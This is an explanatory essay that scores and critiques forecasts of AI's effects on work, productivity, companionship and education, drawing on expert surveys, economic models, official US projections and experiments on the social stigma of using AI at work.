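Only one of these forecasts has resolved. The median expert expected AI to assist 4% of work hours in 2025, and Todd reports that the actual figure was 5.7%. This was another underestimate, but a low baseline may explain it. Panellists saw a figure of 2%, from an early version of a study by Bick and colleagues. A later version put the share in late 2024 at between 1.6% and 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%. An expert who saw that number and assumed no growth would also have forecast about 4%.

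The experts' forecast implied that AI use at work would double in a little over a year. If the 5.7% is comparable with the revised 4.1%, use rose by about 40%. So the experts underestimated the level of adoption and probably overestimated how fast it was growing. I don't count this as evidence of bias in either direction.

The measure may also become less useful. One panellist asked how to count a legal brief that would normally take a lawyer five hours but takes 30 minutes with AI. A survey of working time would record half an hour of assisted work. If AI replaced the lawyer, the survey would record nothing. The share of assisted hours could therefore level off while AI's effect on work was still growing.

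The first companionship forecast resolves in 2027. Other surveys cannot easily be used to check it because they ask about different things. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* found that 27% of American adults who use the internet have social or emotional interactions with AI, and a third of those think of the AI as a friend. The 27% figure is far above the panel's forecast of 10% for 2027, but it includes people who have these interactions only occasionally, so it does not show that the forecast has already been exceeded.

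### Forecasts that are hard to score

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute also asked whether AI would make Americans better or worse at various things over the next 20 years, and it published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's overall effect will be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
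| People will get better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| People will get worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

Experts and the public are both pessimistic about AI's effect on relationships, but they disagree about most other effects, including jobs. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey that Stanford HAI reproduces, 64% of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years and 5% expected more. Among AI experts, 39% expected fewer and 19% expected more.

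These answers are useful as a record of opinion in the mid-2020s, but the questions about personal abilities will be almost impossible to score in 2046. There is no agreed measure of how good Americans are at forming relationships. Even if marriages and friendships declined, people would argue about whether AI was the cause, as they now argue about whether smartphones caused the fall in births. The question of what share of adults use AI for companionship every day is narrower and less interesting, but a survey can answer it.

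The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to get around this problem by asking panellists to predict what the panel itself will say at a later date. This produces a clear answer, but the forecast is then about other people's opinions. Readers of the institute's *Introducing LEAP* objected that the announcement had treated answers to one such question as probabilities of the event itself, and the institute revised it. Suppose a panellist thinks rapid AI progress has a 20% chance of happening by 2030, and that it would be obvious to everyone if it did. She should expect either nearly all of the panel or almost none of it to report rapid progress, so her 20% probability is different from a forecast that 20% of the panel will report it.

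### How well social scientists predict social change

*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) provides some evidence on how well experts forecast social trends in general. It reports two tournaments held in 2020, in which teams of researchers predicted 12 monthly measures for the United States. These covered life satisfaction, positive and negative emotion on social media, support for each main party, political polarisation, and bias concerning race and gender. Each team received a little over three years of past data. In May, 86 teams forecast the next 12 months. In November, 120 teams, some of them new, forecast the remaining six months of that period using updated data.

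The organisers scored each forecast by comparing its error with how much the measure normally moved:

score = average error of the forecast ÷ average change from one month to the next in the past data

If a party's support usually changes by one point a month and a forecast is wrong by three points on average, the forecast's score is 3. Lower scores are better. In the first tournament, the average scores ranged from about 1 to almost 6, depending on the measure.

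The organisers compared the social scientists' forecasts with three simple benchmarks. One predicted the historical average, another started from the latest value and added random changes like those in the past, and the third extended the past trend in a straight line. The social scientists clearly beat all three on only one of 12 measures in the first tournament, people's stated bias about gender and careers, and on five in the second. This comparison is a little harsh, because nobody could have known beforehand which benchmark would do best. In the second tournament, the social scientists were somewhat more accurate than the average of the three.

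The teams also did no better overall than 802 ordinary Americans who saw the same data, although they were more accurate on four of the measures. About half of the teams used only theory or intuition. Those that used past data in a model were more accurate, and simpler models did better than complicated ones. Teams that had published research on the subject were slightly more accurate, but confident teams were no more accurate than the others.

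Many teams in the first tournament predicted too little change. They seem to have started from the most recent figures, and the pandemic then moved several measures in unusual ways before those measures began to return to normal. Fertility forecasters made a different error, expecting a return to normal that did not come. The teams that revised their forecasts in November were no more accurate than teams that had just joined.

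The study covers one very strange year in one country, so it may understate how well social scientists usually forecast. It also provides little evidence about slow changes. In the fertility back-test, recent trends soon lost their predictive value, so a straight line that does well over 12 months could do very badly over the 20 years in which AI might change family life. But the study suggests that a forecast of AI's social effects should have to beat a simple benchmark before anyone relies on it, and none of the panel's forecasts has yet gone through such a test.

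Knowing the subject did not help much in a longer tournament either. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of their questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

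### Is there a consistent direction of error?

There are too few scored forecasts of AI's social effects to show a consistent bias. The table includes the revenue forecasts, although they are only partly about social effects.

| Forecast | Outcome | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2016: stop training radiologists | Record number of US training places in 2025 | Too fast |
| AI agents join the workforce in 2025 | Missed, according to AI Forecast Ledger | Too fast |
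| Expert panel, 2025: AI assists 4% of US work hours that year | 5.7% | Too low, but based on an outdated figure |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July | Too slow |
| *AI 2027*: largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | About $65 billion | Too slow |
| Todd and most others, 2025: no large effect on jobs or GDP by late 2026 | None so far | Right |

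These forecasts only partly support the idea that AI improves faster than people expect while society changes more slowly. Hinton's forecast fits that idea, but the revenue forecasts do not. The forecasts that were too fast also came from lists of famous predictions, while those that were too slow came mostly from surveys and detailed scenarios, so the difference may have more to do with who was forecasting than with what they were forecasting. The two revenue misses are not independent, since both happened because AI sales grew unexpectedly fast in the same year.

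Evidence of bias in fertility forecasts built up over decades of official projections. The expert panel is less than two years old, and its next forecasts about work and companionship resolve in 2027 and 2030. Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* forecasts that AI will reduce college enrolment, most of all in the humanities, but only after 2030 because students who are already enrolled will delay the effect. It is also unclear whether forecasters who do well over a year or two will do well over longer periods. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists this among the questions that can be answered only as the 2030 forecasts from its 2022 tournament resolve.

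Revisions may reveal a pattern before outcomes do. Experts who keep revising a forecast in the same direction are probably learning too little from each surprise, as happened with births in Japan and South Korea. The panel has so far repeated one broad question, about how AI's impact by 2040 will compare with that of earlier technologies. On a ten-point scale, the experts who answered both times raised their average from 7.86 in the summer of 2025 to 8.06 in the spring of 2026, and superforecasters went from 7.50 to 7.89. However, an unbiased forecaster might also have made a single upward revision after a year of fast progress.

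## Theory and incentives in forecasts about AI

The UN's original fertility model projected a rise in every low-fertility country because the demographers who built it had fixed the long-run level at 2.1. Many forecasts of AI's social effects also depend on an assumption that recent data can't confirm. Some economists assume that displaced workers will find other work. Some researchers expect slow change because organisations change slowly, while others expect very fast change because they expect AI to do AI research. There are reasonable arguments for each view, and we can say in advance what would count against it.

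### Other work for displaced workers

Economists usually study automation by dividing jobs into tasks. In the models that *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes, a firm assigns each task to workers or machines, whichever costs less. As AI improves, some tasks move from workers to machines. But new technology also creates tasks that people do better. A firm that automates its bookkeeping, for example, may need someone to check the results. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) treats the distinction between replacing workers in existing tasks and creating new tasks for them as central to the research.

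In this framework, the new tasks need not make up for the lost ones. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), found that there is always enough work for people if automation is slow enough. They also found that wages collapse if there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be and machines reach it.

Some models do assume that employment recovers. Korinek, Jones and colleagues built one at Anthropic's research institute, described in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026). It divides workers into two groups, and AI takes over tasks only in "cognitive" occupations, such as management, sales and office work. Workers who lose these jobs look for others in the rest of the economy, where demand for labour grows because AI has made the country richer.

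In the model, employment in the two groups moves towards targets that always add up to the labour force minus 3.8%, the normal level of unemployment. That level is "unaffected by AI by construction". Unemployment can stay above it for some years because wages adjust slowly and people need time to find work in a new field. But the model can't produce a permanent shortage of jobs, just as the UN's equation couldn't produce a country that stayed at 1.3 children per woman.

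The economists ran three scenarios, which differ in how capable and widely used AI becomes and in how hard it is to change occupation.

| Scenario | GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | Effect on workers by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% higher | Unemployment 0.1 points higher |
| Substantial | 8.3% higher | 4% fewer cognitive jobs |
| Extreme | 32% higher | Nearly one in five cognitive workers unemployed |

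Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to these scenarios, which stop at 2030 largely because the model leaves out rapid progress in robotics. That omission matters a lot for longer forecasts, since in the model the jobs open to displaced office workers are ones that AI does not do.

The best argument that employment will recover is that it has before. About two-fifths of American workers had farm jobs in 1900 and fewer than 2% do now, yet most people who want work can find it. Many other countries went through the same change, so this is much better evidence than forecasters ever had for a return to two children per woman. But after tractors replaced farm workers, there were still plenty of tasks that no machine could do, and the theory depends on that remaining true.

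A lasting fall in the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have jobs would count against the model if it followed heavy losses of office work and continued while the economy was growing. Wages would be a second check, because in the model's extreme scenario pay outside cognitive occupations ends up 34% higher than it would have been without AI. If office jobs disappeared and electricians' and nurses' pay did not rise faster than before, the model would be missing something important.

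### Acemoglu's estimate

The economist Daron Acemoglu used the task framework in 2024 to estimate how much AI would raise productivity over ten years. His paper, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, a result about how savings in one part of an economy add up:

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

Productivity here means total factor productivity, or how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. The calculation needs four numbers:

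1. AI could help with about 19.9% of tasks.
2. Firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those tasks within ten years.
3. AI cuts the labour cost of a task by 27%, based on early studies of call-centre work and writing.
4. Labour makes up 57% of the cost of these tasks.

The first two numbers give the share of tasks affected, 0.199 × 0.23, or 4.6%. The other two give the average saving, 0.27 × 0.57, or 15.4%. Multiplying the results gives a gain of about 0.7% over the whole decade. An early draft had 0.71%, and the later version has no more than 0.66%. Acemoglu thought even this might be too high, because the early studies covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. The draft's lower estimate, which allowed for harder tasks, was under 0.55%, according to Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). The effect on GDP is somewhat larger, at 1.1% to 1.6% over ten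 years, as reported in MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*

The arithmetic is sound, but the answer depends on numbers from the first years of generative AI. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, not language models. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) repeats the calculation with a productivity effect of 175.1%, projected from experiments with newer models, and gets a gain of about 20%.

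That reply also makes two other changes. It applies the effect to all 19.9% of tasks, rather than only the 23% of those tasks where firms would find AI profitable. It also treats a productivity gain as if it were an equal cost saving. A worker who gets 175.1% more done in an hour lowers the labour cost of each task by about 64%, and no saving can be more than 100%. The table separates these changes.

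| Saving on labour | Exposed tasks where firms use AI | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 27% (Acemoglu) | 23% | 0.7% |
| 27% | 100% | 3.1% |
| 64% | 23% | 1.7% |
| 64% | 100% | 7.2% |
| 175.1% (*Scaling Laws*) | 100% | 19.9% |

Hulten's theorem is only reliable for small changes, so the estimates in the lower rows are rough. Still, a forecaster who accepts the newer experiments but keeps Acemoglu's view of adoption gets 1.7%, which is much closer to Acemoglu's answer than to 20%. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how many firms will use AI and what they will use it for.

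The definition of exposure matters too. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses the same framework with newer data. It counts a job as exposed only if AI could automate at least half of its activities, which excludes a job where AI could do 49% of the work.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI* makes a different objection, that the paper claims to estimate AI's whole effect on the economy but leaves out the most important ways AI could affect it. The objection is fair, because the calculation covers savings on tasks that people already do and so omits the effects of faster science and new products. It works best as an estimate of what the AI of 2023 would do if it spread slowly and did not improve much. As a ten-year forecast, it resembles the Japanese projections that had fertility ending close to its latest rate, except that fertility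 can rise or fall, while AI's capabilities have so far mostly risen.

### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow change in their 2025 paper "AI as Normal Technology", which Prospect calls important but less hyped than the warnings of "AI prophets". In November 2026 they and Rishi Bommasani published another version of the argument, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. The three call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the systems can do. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

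A hospital that buys an AI system still has to test it, train staff, decide who is responsible for mistakes and perhaps change how it schedules patients. These steps take time, and a better model would still require most of them. Similarly, factories could buy electric motors in the 1880s, but the motors did not raise productivity much until the 1920s, after owners had rearranged their buildings around them.

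The theory fits what has happened so far. AI could read many scans years ago, yet American hospitals are training more radiologists than ever. By late 2026, AI had not had a large effect on total employment or GDP. Unlike the assumption that fertility would return to 2.1, the theory also describes a mechanism that researchers can observe in individual firms.

However, we can't infer much about 2035 from small effects up to 2026. Korinek and colleagues point out that muted effects on jobs could mean either that AI's impact will stay modest or that a much larger change has only just started. Almost all of the difference between their three scenarios comes after 2027. Fertility forecasts with different long-run levels were also hard to tell apart for the first five years.

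A critic who writes as oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks the 2025 essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Even if they would, that has no bearing on whether the essay is right. A better objection is that an AI agent can write the software that connects it to a company's records, whereas an electric motor could not help an owner redesign the factory. If writing that software turns out to be the slow part of adoption, the history of earlier technologies is a poor guide.

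Rising sales of AI would be weak evidence against the theory, since a few heavy users could account for them. Rapid reorganisation in hospitals, courts and schools would be much stronger evidence, because the theory predicts the longest delays there. The share of work hours that AI assists offers a numerical test. The median expert surveyed by Murphy and colleagues expects that share to reach 18% in the United States by 2030, and 50% would be hard to describe as slow. Supporters would need to commit to such a threshold beforehand, because almost any pace is slow compared with some prediction.

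### Automated research

The argument for very rapid change is that AI systems will increasingly do the research that improves AI, so each generation will help build a better one sooner. In their introduction to *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek note that the leaders of AI companies talk about matching human intelligence within years rather than decades.

Two things favour this view. AI research happens largely on computers, so a company can automate much of it without waiting for hospitals or schools to change. AI has also improved at mathematics far faster than nearly all forecasters expected, so it is risky to assume that it cannot do research.

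Whether progress then accelerates depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. In the model by Korinek and colleagues, the long-run effect is

rise in the stock of ideas ≈ 0.35 × rise in research input

with both rises measured in logarithms. In the extreme scenario, research input is about 32% higher in 2030 than it would have been without AI. If it stayed that much higher, the stock of ideas would eventually be about 10% larger. But ideas accumulate slowly, and by 2030 it is only 0.6% larger.

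This result mostly follows from how the economists built the model, so it is weaker evidence against a research explosion than it looks. In the model, research takes the same share of GDP with or without AI, and better ideas do not make AI more capable. Any gains from AI improving itself have to be included in the assumed savings on each task. Korinek and colleagues say their result is probably a lower bound and that models with this feedback can produce explosive growth. Neither kind of model can settle whether a research explosion will happen, because the answer depends on whether the economist includes the feedback.

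*Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, a review of this research, concludes that automating research would speed up an economic transformation but might not cause one on its own. Fully automating production would cause one more reliably, because machines could then build more machines. So even if AI research accelerates enormously, work and family life might not change until much later. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also take automated research seriously, but they don't assume it leads to superintelligence.

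The clearest evidence against the theory would be a company whose AI systems did most of its research for several years while its models improved no faster than before. That would suggest something else, such as the supply of chips for experiments, was limiting progress. A single year of faster progress would not prove the theory, because extra money and computing power could also cause it.

### How official projections treat AI

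The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes ten-year employment projections every year. In the latest, *Employment Projections* (2026), it expects total employment to grow by 3.5%, or 5.9 million jobs, between 2025 and 2035, after growing by 10.9% in the previous decade. It expects AI to create jobs in data centres, electricity supply and computing, and to reduce them in office work, sales and perhaps the arts. The Bureau projects that office and administrative support will lose 752,100 jobs, the most of any occupational group.

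The Bureau of Labor Statistics starts from historical data and then adjusts for things missing from that data, such as new technology. It says it generally applies these adjustments "conservatively", for example when there is convincing evidence of a lasting change. Its projections changed very little between August 2025 and August 2026, although AI improved a great deal. The older figures come from the Bureau's *Employment Projections* (2025) and an overview it published.

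| Projected change in jobs | 2024–34 | 2025–35 |
|---|---|---|
| All occupations | +3.1% | +3.5% |
| Office and administrative support | −3.9% | −4.0% |
| Sales | −2.0% | −1.4% |
| Production | −1.1% | −0.4% |

These forecasts cover slightly different decades, and a year of better models may be a poor guide to how many clerks employers will want in 2035. But the early results cast some doubt on the small projected decline in office work, about 0.4% a year. According to the Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses*, employment in 18 occupations that the Bureau had flagged as exposed to AI fell by 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8%. Excluding medical secretaries, whose numbers are growing along with health care, employment in the flagged occupations fell by 1.6%. The projection covers a different group of occupations, and employers may have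 cut some of these jobs for other reasons, so it would take several more years like this to show that the projection is wrong.

With its latest projections, the Bureau of Labor Statistics also began sorting occupations into four levels of exposure to AI, as its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* explains. It combined three studies of what AI could do in each job with two of how people use it. The first three assume AI capabilities from mid-2023 or earlier, and one of them used GPT-3.5 Turbo to rate the tasks. The Bureau warns that the categories are not forecasts of employment or wages, but a student choosing a career could easily miss that, as many readers of Frey and Osborne missed a similar warning.

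The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expects AI to add 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth from 2026 to 2036, according to AEI. Over ten years, that would make output about 1% higher than it would have been without AI (Fortune, 2026). The CBO projects economic growth of 1.8% a year in 2027 and 2028, with reduced immigration offsetting some of the benefit from AI (Congressional Budget Office, 2026).

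The CBO's 1% is close to Acemoglu's estimate for GDP and below the 1.6% that AI adds by 2030 in the modest scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the least dramatic of their three. A central forecast this low may be right, but it leaves little room for error on the low side.

Both agencies could correct their figures fairly quickly. The Bureau will publish its next projections in 2027. The CBO's February 2026 outlook was its first full ten-year forecast since January 2025, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO Releases February 2026 Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026). But Social Security's trustees also report every year, and they were still slow to lower their fertility assumption.

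### What AI companies gain from large forecasts

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, so the rise did not come at the early end of his timeline. The full forecast can't be scored until 2030, and even then scoring it will be hard because he said "could" and gave no probability.

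Amodei's company has an interest in people believing the first half of this claim, because investors should pay more for a system that can replace junior lawyers and analysts than for one that helps them write emails. But the warning could also hurt the company, since frightened voters may want stricter regulation. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 and found that losing jobs to AI was the most common fear in every state, shared by 64% of people.

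Amodei has also said things that a salesman would avoid. According to *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* (Constantin, 2026), he said in August 2026, weeks before Anthropic was expected to list its shares, that the fairest criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not delivered. Candour can win over investors too, so this doesn't prove that he is unbiased, but it does show that we can't work out his forecasts from his financial interests.

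Anthropic's staff also expect much more from AI than the public does. In August 2026 the company asked 1,334 employees and 10,980 US adults mostly the same questions. The table combines results from *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) and a Korean summary of the survey, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (PyTorchKR, 2026).

| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
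| Average share of own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| Think AI could handle four-fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | 5% | Over half |
| Say a task now takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% | 59% |
| US economic growth in 2030 implied by the median answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The questions about work went to adults with jobs, and the one about time saved to those who use AI at work.

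In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, to about the same degree. Sacher and colleagues therefore think the groups have similar ideas about how the labour market works but different experiences of AI. Beliefs about how much time AI saves explain more of the gap in implied growth than any other factor. The economists and other experts in an earlier survey disagreed mainly about how very capable AI would affect the economy, so the source of disagreement seems to depend on who is surveyed.

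The growth figures need to be interpreted carefully because nobody in the survey predicted them. The economists calculated them by putting people's answers into Anthropic's own model, which turned the public's moderate-sounding expectations into growth three times the CBO's forecast. When other researchers asked people directly about growth, the typical answer was about 2.5%.

The gap between staff and public could come from self-interest, since employees may own shares in the company. It could equally come from their work, since many of them write software, where AI saves a lot of time. Or it could arise because people who expect rapid progress are more likely to apply to Anthropic. Researchers could learn more by asking programmers at companies that don't sell AI the same questions. If their answers were close to those of Anthropic's staff, experience of using AI to write software would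 be the more likely explanation.

The record on capabilities is also a reason not to dismiss company leaders' forecasts because of their financial interests. In Todd's scoring, their forecasts were slightly too optimistic but more accurate than those of the public, superforecasters and most AI experts. The leaders had seen unreleased models and knew what their researchers were working on.

AI developers' advantage in predicting AI's capabilities does not extend to predicting how many trainees a law firm will hire. Amodei's warning combines a forecast about what AI will be able to do with a forecast about how employers will respond, and his industry's record supports only the first. Hinton was in much the same position when he advised against training radiologists.

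### What governments gain

Governments like forecasts of high growth, and the expected gains from AI can support such forecasts. But governments may also play down the risk of mass unemployment, since forecasting it would alarm voters and raise awkward questions about what ministers plan to do.

The Trump administration expects the economy to grow by 3.0% a year through 2036, AEI reports, compared with the CBO's 1.8%. After ten years at these rates, the economy would be about 12% larger under the administration's forecast than under the CBO's. Lawder and Cowan, who reported on the CBO's outlook, write that officials had predicted growth of 3% to 4% for 2026, amid rising investment in factories and AI data centres. AI is only part of the difference, because the two also disagree about the effects of tax and immigration policy.

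The CBO's cautious assumption about AI's effect on growth makes its budget forecast look worse than a larger effect would, because faster growth brings in more tax. The forecast has federal debt rising from 99% of GDP in 2025 to 120% in 2036. An office that wanted to please politicians would have had a good excuse to assume a larger effect.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics is harder to judge, because forecasting only a small fall in office jobs is convenient for any government, but the Bureau's stated rule of waiting for convincing evidence would produce the same forecast. To separate the two explanations, researchers could check whether the Bureau is equally slow to raise its projections for occupations that gain from AI. It already expects 34.6% more data scientists by 2035. If it kept raising figures like that after a year or two of evidence, but needed five years to lower its forecast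 for clerks, caution alone would not explain the difference.

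## Status and imitation in the use of AI

A worker who could save an hour with AI may not use it if her manager would think less of her. A parent who distrusts AI may still pay for it because other people's children have it. In the economic models behind many forecasts, a firm gives a task to AI when that costs less than paying a person. A forecaster who ignores the worker's and the parent's motives may overestimate or underestimate how fast AI spreads, because the first slows it and the second speeds it up.

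### Reputation at work

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments, with 4,439 participants, that tested whether people think less of colleagues who use AI. *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes each experiment.

In the first experiment, 497 people imagined doing a task at work with either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard tool. Those in the AI group expected managers and colleagues to see them as lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and they were less willing to say which tool they had used. In the second, 1,215 people read short descriptions of employees who had help from AI, help from a person, or no help. They rated the AI users as lazier, less competent and less independent than the others, whatever the employee's age, gender or occupation.

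In the third experiment, 1,718 people acted as hiring managers and chose between candidates who used AI every day and candidates who never did. The managers' pay depended on how well their chosen candidate performed. Managers who didn't use AI tended to pick candidates who didn't either, while managers who used it often were more likely to prefer daily users. The last experiment, with 1,006 people, compared types of work. The penalty for using AI was clearest for manual tasks, such as writing notes by hand. For a digital task that suited AI, such as sending personalised emails, the penalty disappeared and AI users had a slight advantage.

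The participants were judging strangers from a few lines of text. Reif told Dolan that the effect might be weaker when people already know that a colleague works hard. But a field experiment suggests that workers avoid AI for fear of such judgements, even when avoiding it makes their work worse.

For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers through Upwork to sort images into categories. They gave an answer, saw an AI system's recommendation, and could then change their answer. An HR specialist's ratings helped decide who would be invited back at double the pay. When the specialist could see only their accuracy, workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases. When the specialist could also see how often they switched, this fell to 26.2%, and accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. Almog had told the workers that the specialist was supposed to rate them only on how accurate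 they were likely to be next time.

The workers' fears had some basis. Almog later had some of them rate one another, and tied their pay to the accuracy of the person they were paired with. They still marked people down for relying on AI. Following three more AI recommendations lowered a worker's rating slightly more than one wrong answer did.

### How the stigma could fade

The penalty for using AI may depend on whether the person judging uses it. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025), engineers reviewed identical code and rated its author's competence 9% lower when they believed the author had used AI. The reviewers worked at a large Chinese technology company where 41% had adopted AI, according to *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026). Reviewers who had not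 adopted it imposed a penalty of 0.46 standard deviations, compared with 0.02 among those who had.

If those two figures stayed the same as more people adopted AI, the average penalty would be

average penalty = 0.46 × (1 − *a*) + 0.02 × *a*

where *a* is the share of reviewers who use AI. At 41% the formula gives 0.28, close to the 0.31 that the researchers measured. At 80% it gives 0.11, and at 98% only 0.03. Each new user would make it a little safer for the next person to start, so adoption could be slow at first and then speed up.

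This calculation assumes that people who adopt AI late, perhaps because their employer insists, will judge others as kindly as early enthusiasts do. Butler and colleagues provide a partial test, because 97.8% of the 447 Microsoft engineers in their experiment had used AI to write code. Each engineer reviewed the same four pieces of code, with randomly varied labels describing the author of each. Authors labelled as AI users scored 0.07 standard deviations lower on competence, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The engineers did pay some attention to the labels, because they rated code lower when the label gave its author a junior job title.

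Some of them may have overlooked the AI label, though, since it was in a short note attached to the code. Microsoft also sells AI tools, so its engineers may be unusually comfortable with them. Butler and colleagues report that Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, who ran thirteen experiments on trust, expect the penalty to last. In those experiments, the penalty was smaller among people who liked technology but did not disappear. Almog's freelancers also penalised one another even though they had all just used AI for the same job. People who use AI themselves may still attach a stigma to it if they think a good worker shouldn't need it.

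### Hidden use

Stigma also makes AI use hard to measure. The workers interviewed for *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) removed signs of AI from their work to avoid being judged, so their colleagues were less aware of how common AI use was. One person interviewed for *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) talked openly about AI with friends but kept quiet about it in the lab.

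Suppose 60% of the people in an office use AI and half of them hide it, so their colleagues see only 30%. In a threshold model, someone who would start once 40% of colleagues were using AI keeps waiting. If the manager then asks everyone to be open, the visible share rises to 60% in a day although nobody has changed how they work, and the people who were waiting may start. Fuqua School of Business' *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?* similarly recommends that managers use AI openly to show that it is acceptable.

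A survey taken before and after such a change could show a sudden jump in AI use, partly because people had started to answer honestly. A forecaster who extended that jump would overestimate future use. The tempo effect caused demographers a similar problem. Almog cites research in which people under-reported their AI use even in a university survey with little at stake. The expert panel's forecasts about AI at work could have the same problem, since the figures for assisted hours come from surveys.

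Hidden use may be less common than these interviews suggest. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) asked 474 students at a liberal arts college what share of their peers regularly used AI for schoolwork. The average guess was 64.5%, and 62.0% of the students said they used AI at least occasionally during the semester. The comparison is inexact because one question was about regular use and the other about at least occasional use, and some students may have hidden their use from the researchers. But if people's guesses are usually this accurate, there is no large group of secret users, and the stigma would probably fade gradually.

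For now, stigma slows the adoption of AI at work. Adoption could later speed up, partly because the stigma weakens, but the evidence for a sudden change is mostly a plausible mechanism and a few interviews.

### Competition between families

Students are embarrassed about AI too. Most of the 19 computing students in *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026) hid their AI use from classmates and instructors. One switched to another browser tab when a professor walked past. But students also have to compete with classmates who use AI.

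In the college survey, groups of students who used AI more also thought that more of their peers used it. They may have started because their classmates had, or they may have assumed that other people were like them. The survey can't separate these explanations.

The best evidence comes from *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (2025), in which Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues asked roughly 2,000 parents of teenagers in the United States, Canada and Britain how much they would pay for a three-month AI subscription worth $60. To encourage honest answers, the economists picked one parent in 100 and drew a random sum of money for each. Parents whose figure was higher than the sum received the subscription and the others received the money, so a parent could only lose by giving a false figure.

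Each parent said how much they would pay if 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their area used AI. The economists used the case closest to the real share. On average, parents would pay $1.83 more for every ten-point rise in the percentage of teenagers using AI. They would therefore pay about $11 more at 80% than at 20%, an increase of more than 60%.

Some parents, chosen at random, also read that high-school students who had used AI without restrictions later scored nearly 20% lower on a quantitative reasoning test taken without it. These parents became much more pessimistic about AI's effect on children's skills but would still pay almost exactly as much for it. In the main experiment, however, 57% of them would have preferred that no student used AI, compared with 44% of the other parents. South Korean parents are in a similar position when they spend heavily on tutoring because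 other families do.

Fear of falling behind is a more likely explanation than parents assuming that a product must be good if most teenagers use it. The economists tested for that assumption in a later experiment by telling some parents that 40% of teenagers used AI and others that 80% did. The two groups had similar opinions of AI's quality.

The size of the effect is less certain. The parents saw all four cases together, and some may have raised their figures because they thought they were expected to. Only about half of those who began understood the payment rule well enough to continue. The experiment also measured what parents would pay, which may not reflect how teenagers behave.

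Competition of this kind speeds adoption, but it may now bring in few new users, because parents reported that about 93% of the teenagers already had some experience of AI. Its larger effect now may be to make families pay for better models or let their children use AI more often.

### The fall in computing enrolment

Many people can also turn away from something at the same time. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) reports that undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell by 12.4% at American four-year colleges and 12.3% at two-year colleges in autumn 2026. The Center gives no cause, but the EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) connects enrolment trends with the uncertainty AI has created in technology jobs.

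Total undergraduate enrolment rose by 0.6%, and enrolment in health subjects at four-year colleges rose by 6.2%. If AI has influenced these figures, it has so far changed what students choose to study rather than whether they go to college.

The fall also follows a long boom. MarketWatch (2026) reports that the number of computer science undergraduates at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville grew from 291 in 2015 to 672 in 2024, then dropped to 555 in 2025, which is still nearly twice the 2015 figure. At Carleton College in Minnesota, 73 final-year students are majoring in computer science, but only 34 in the year below.

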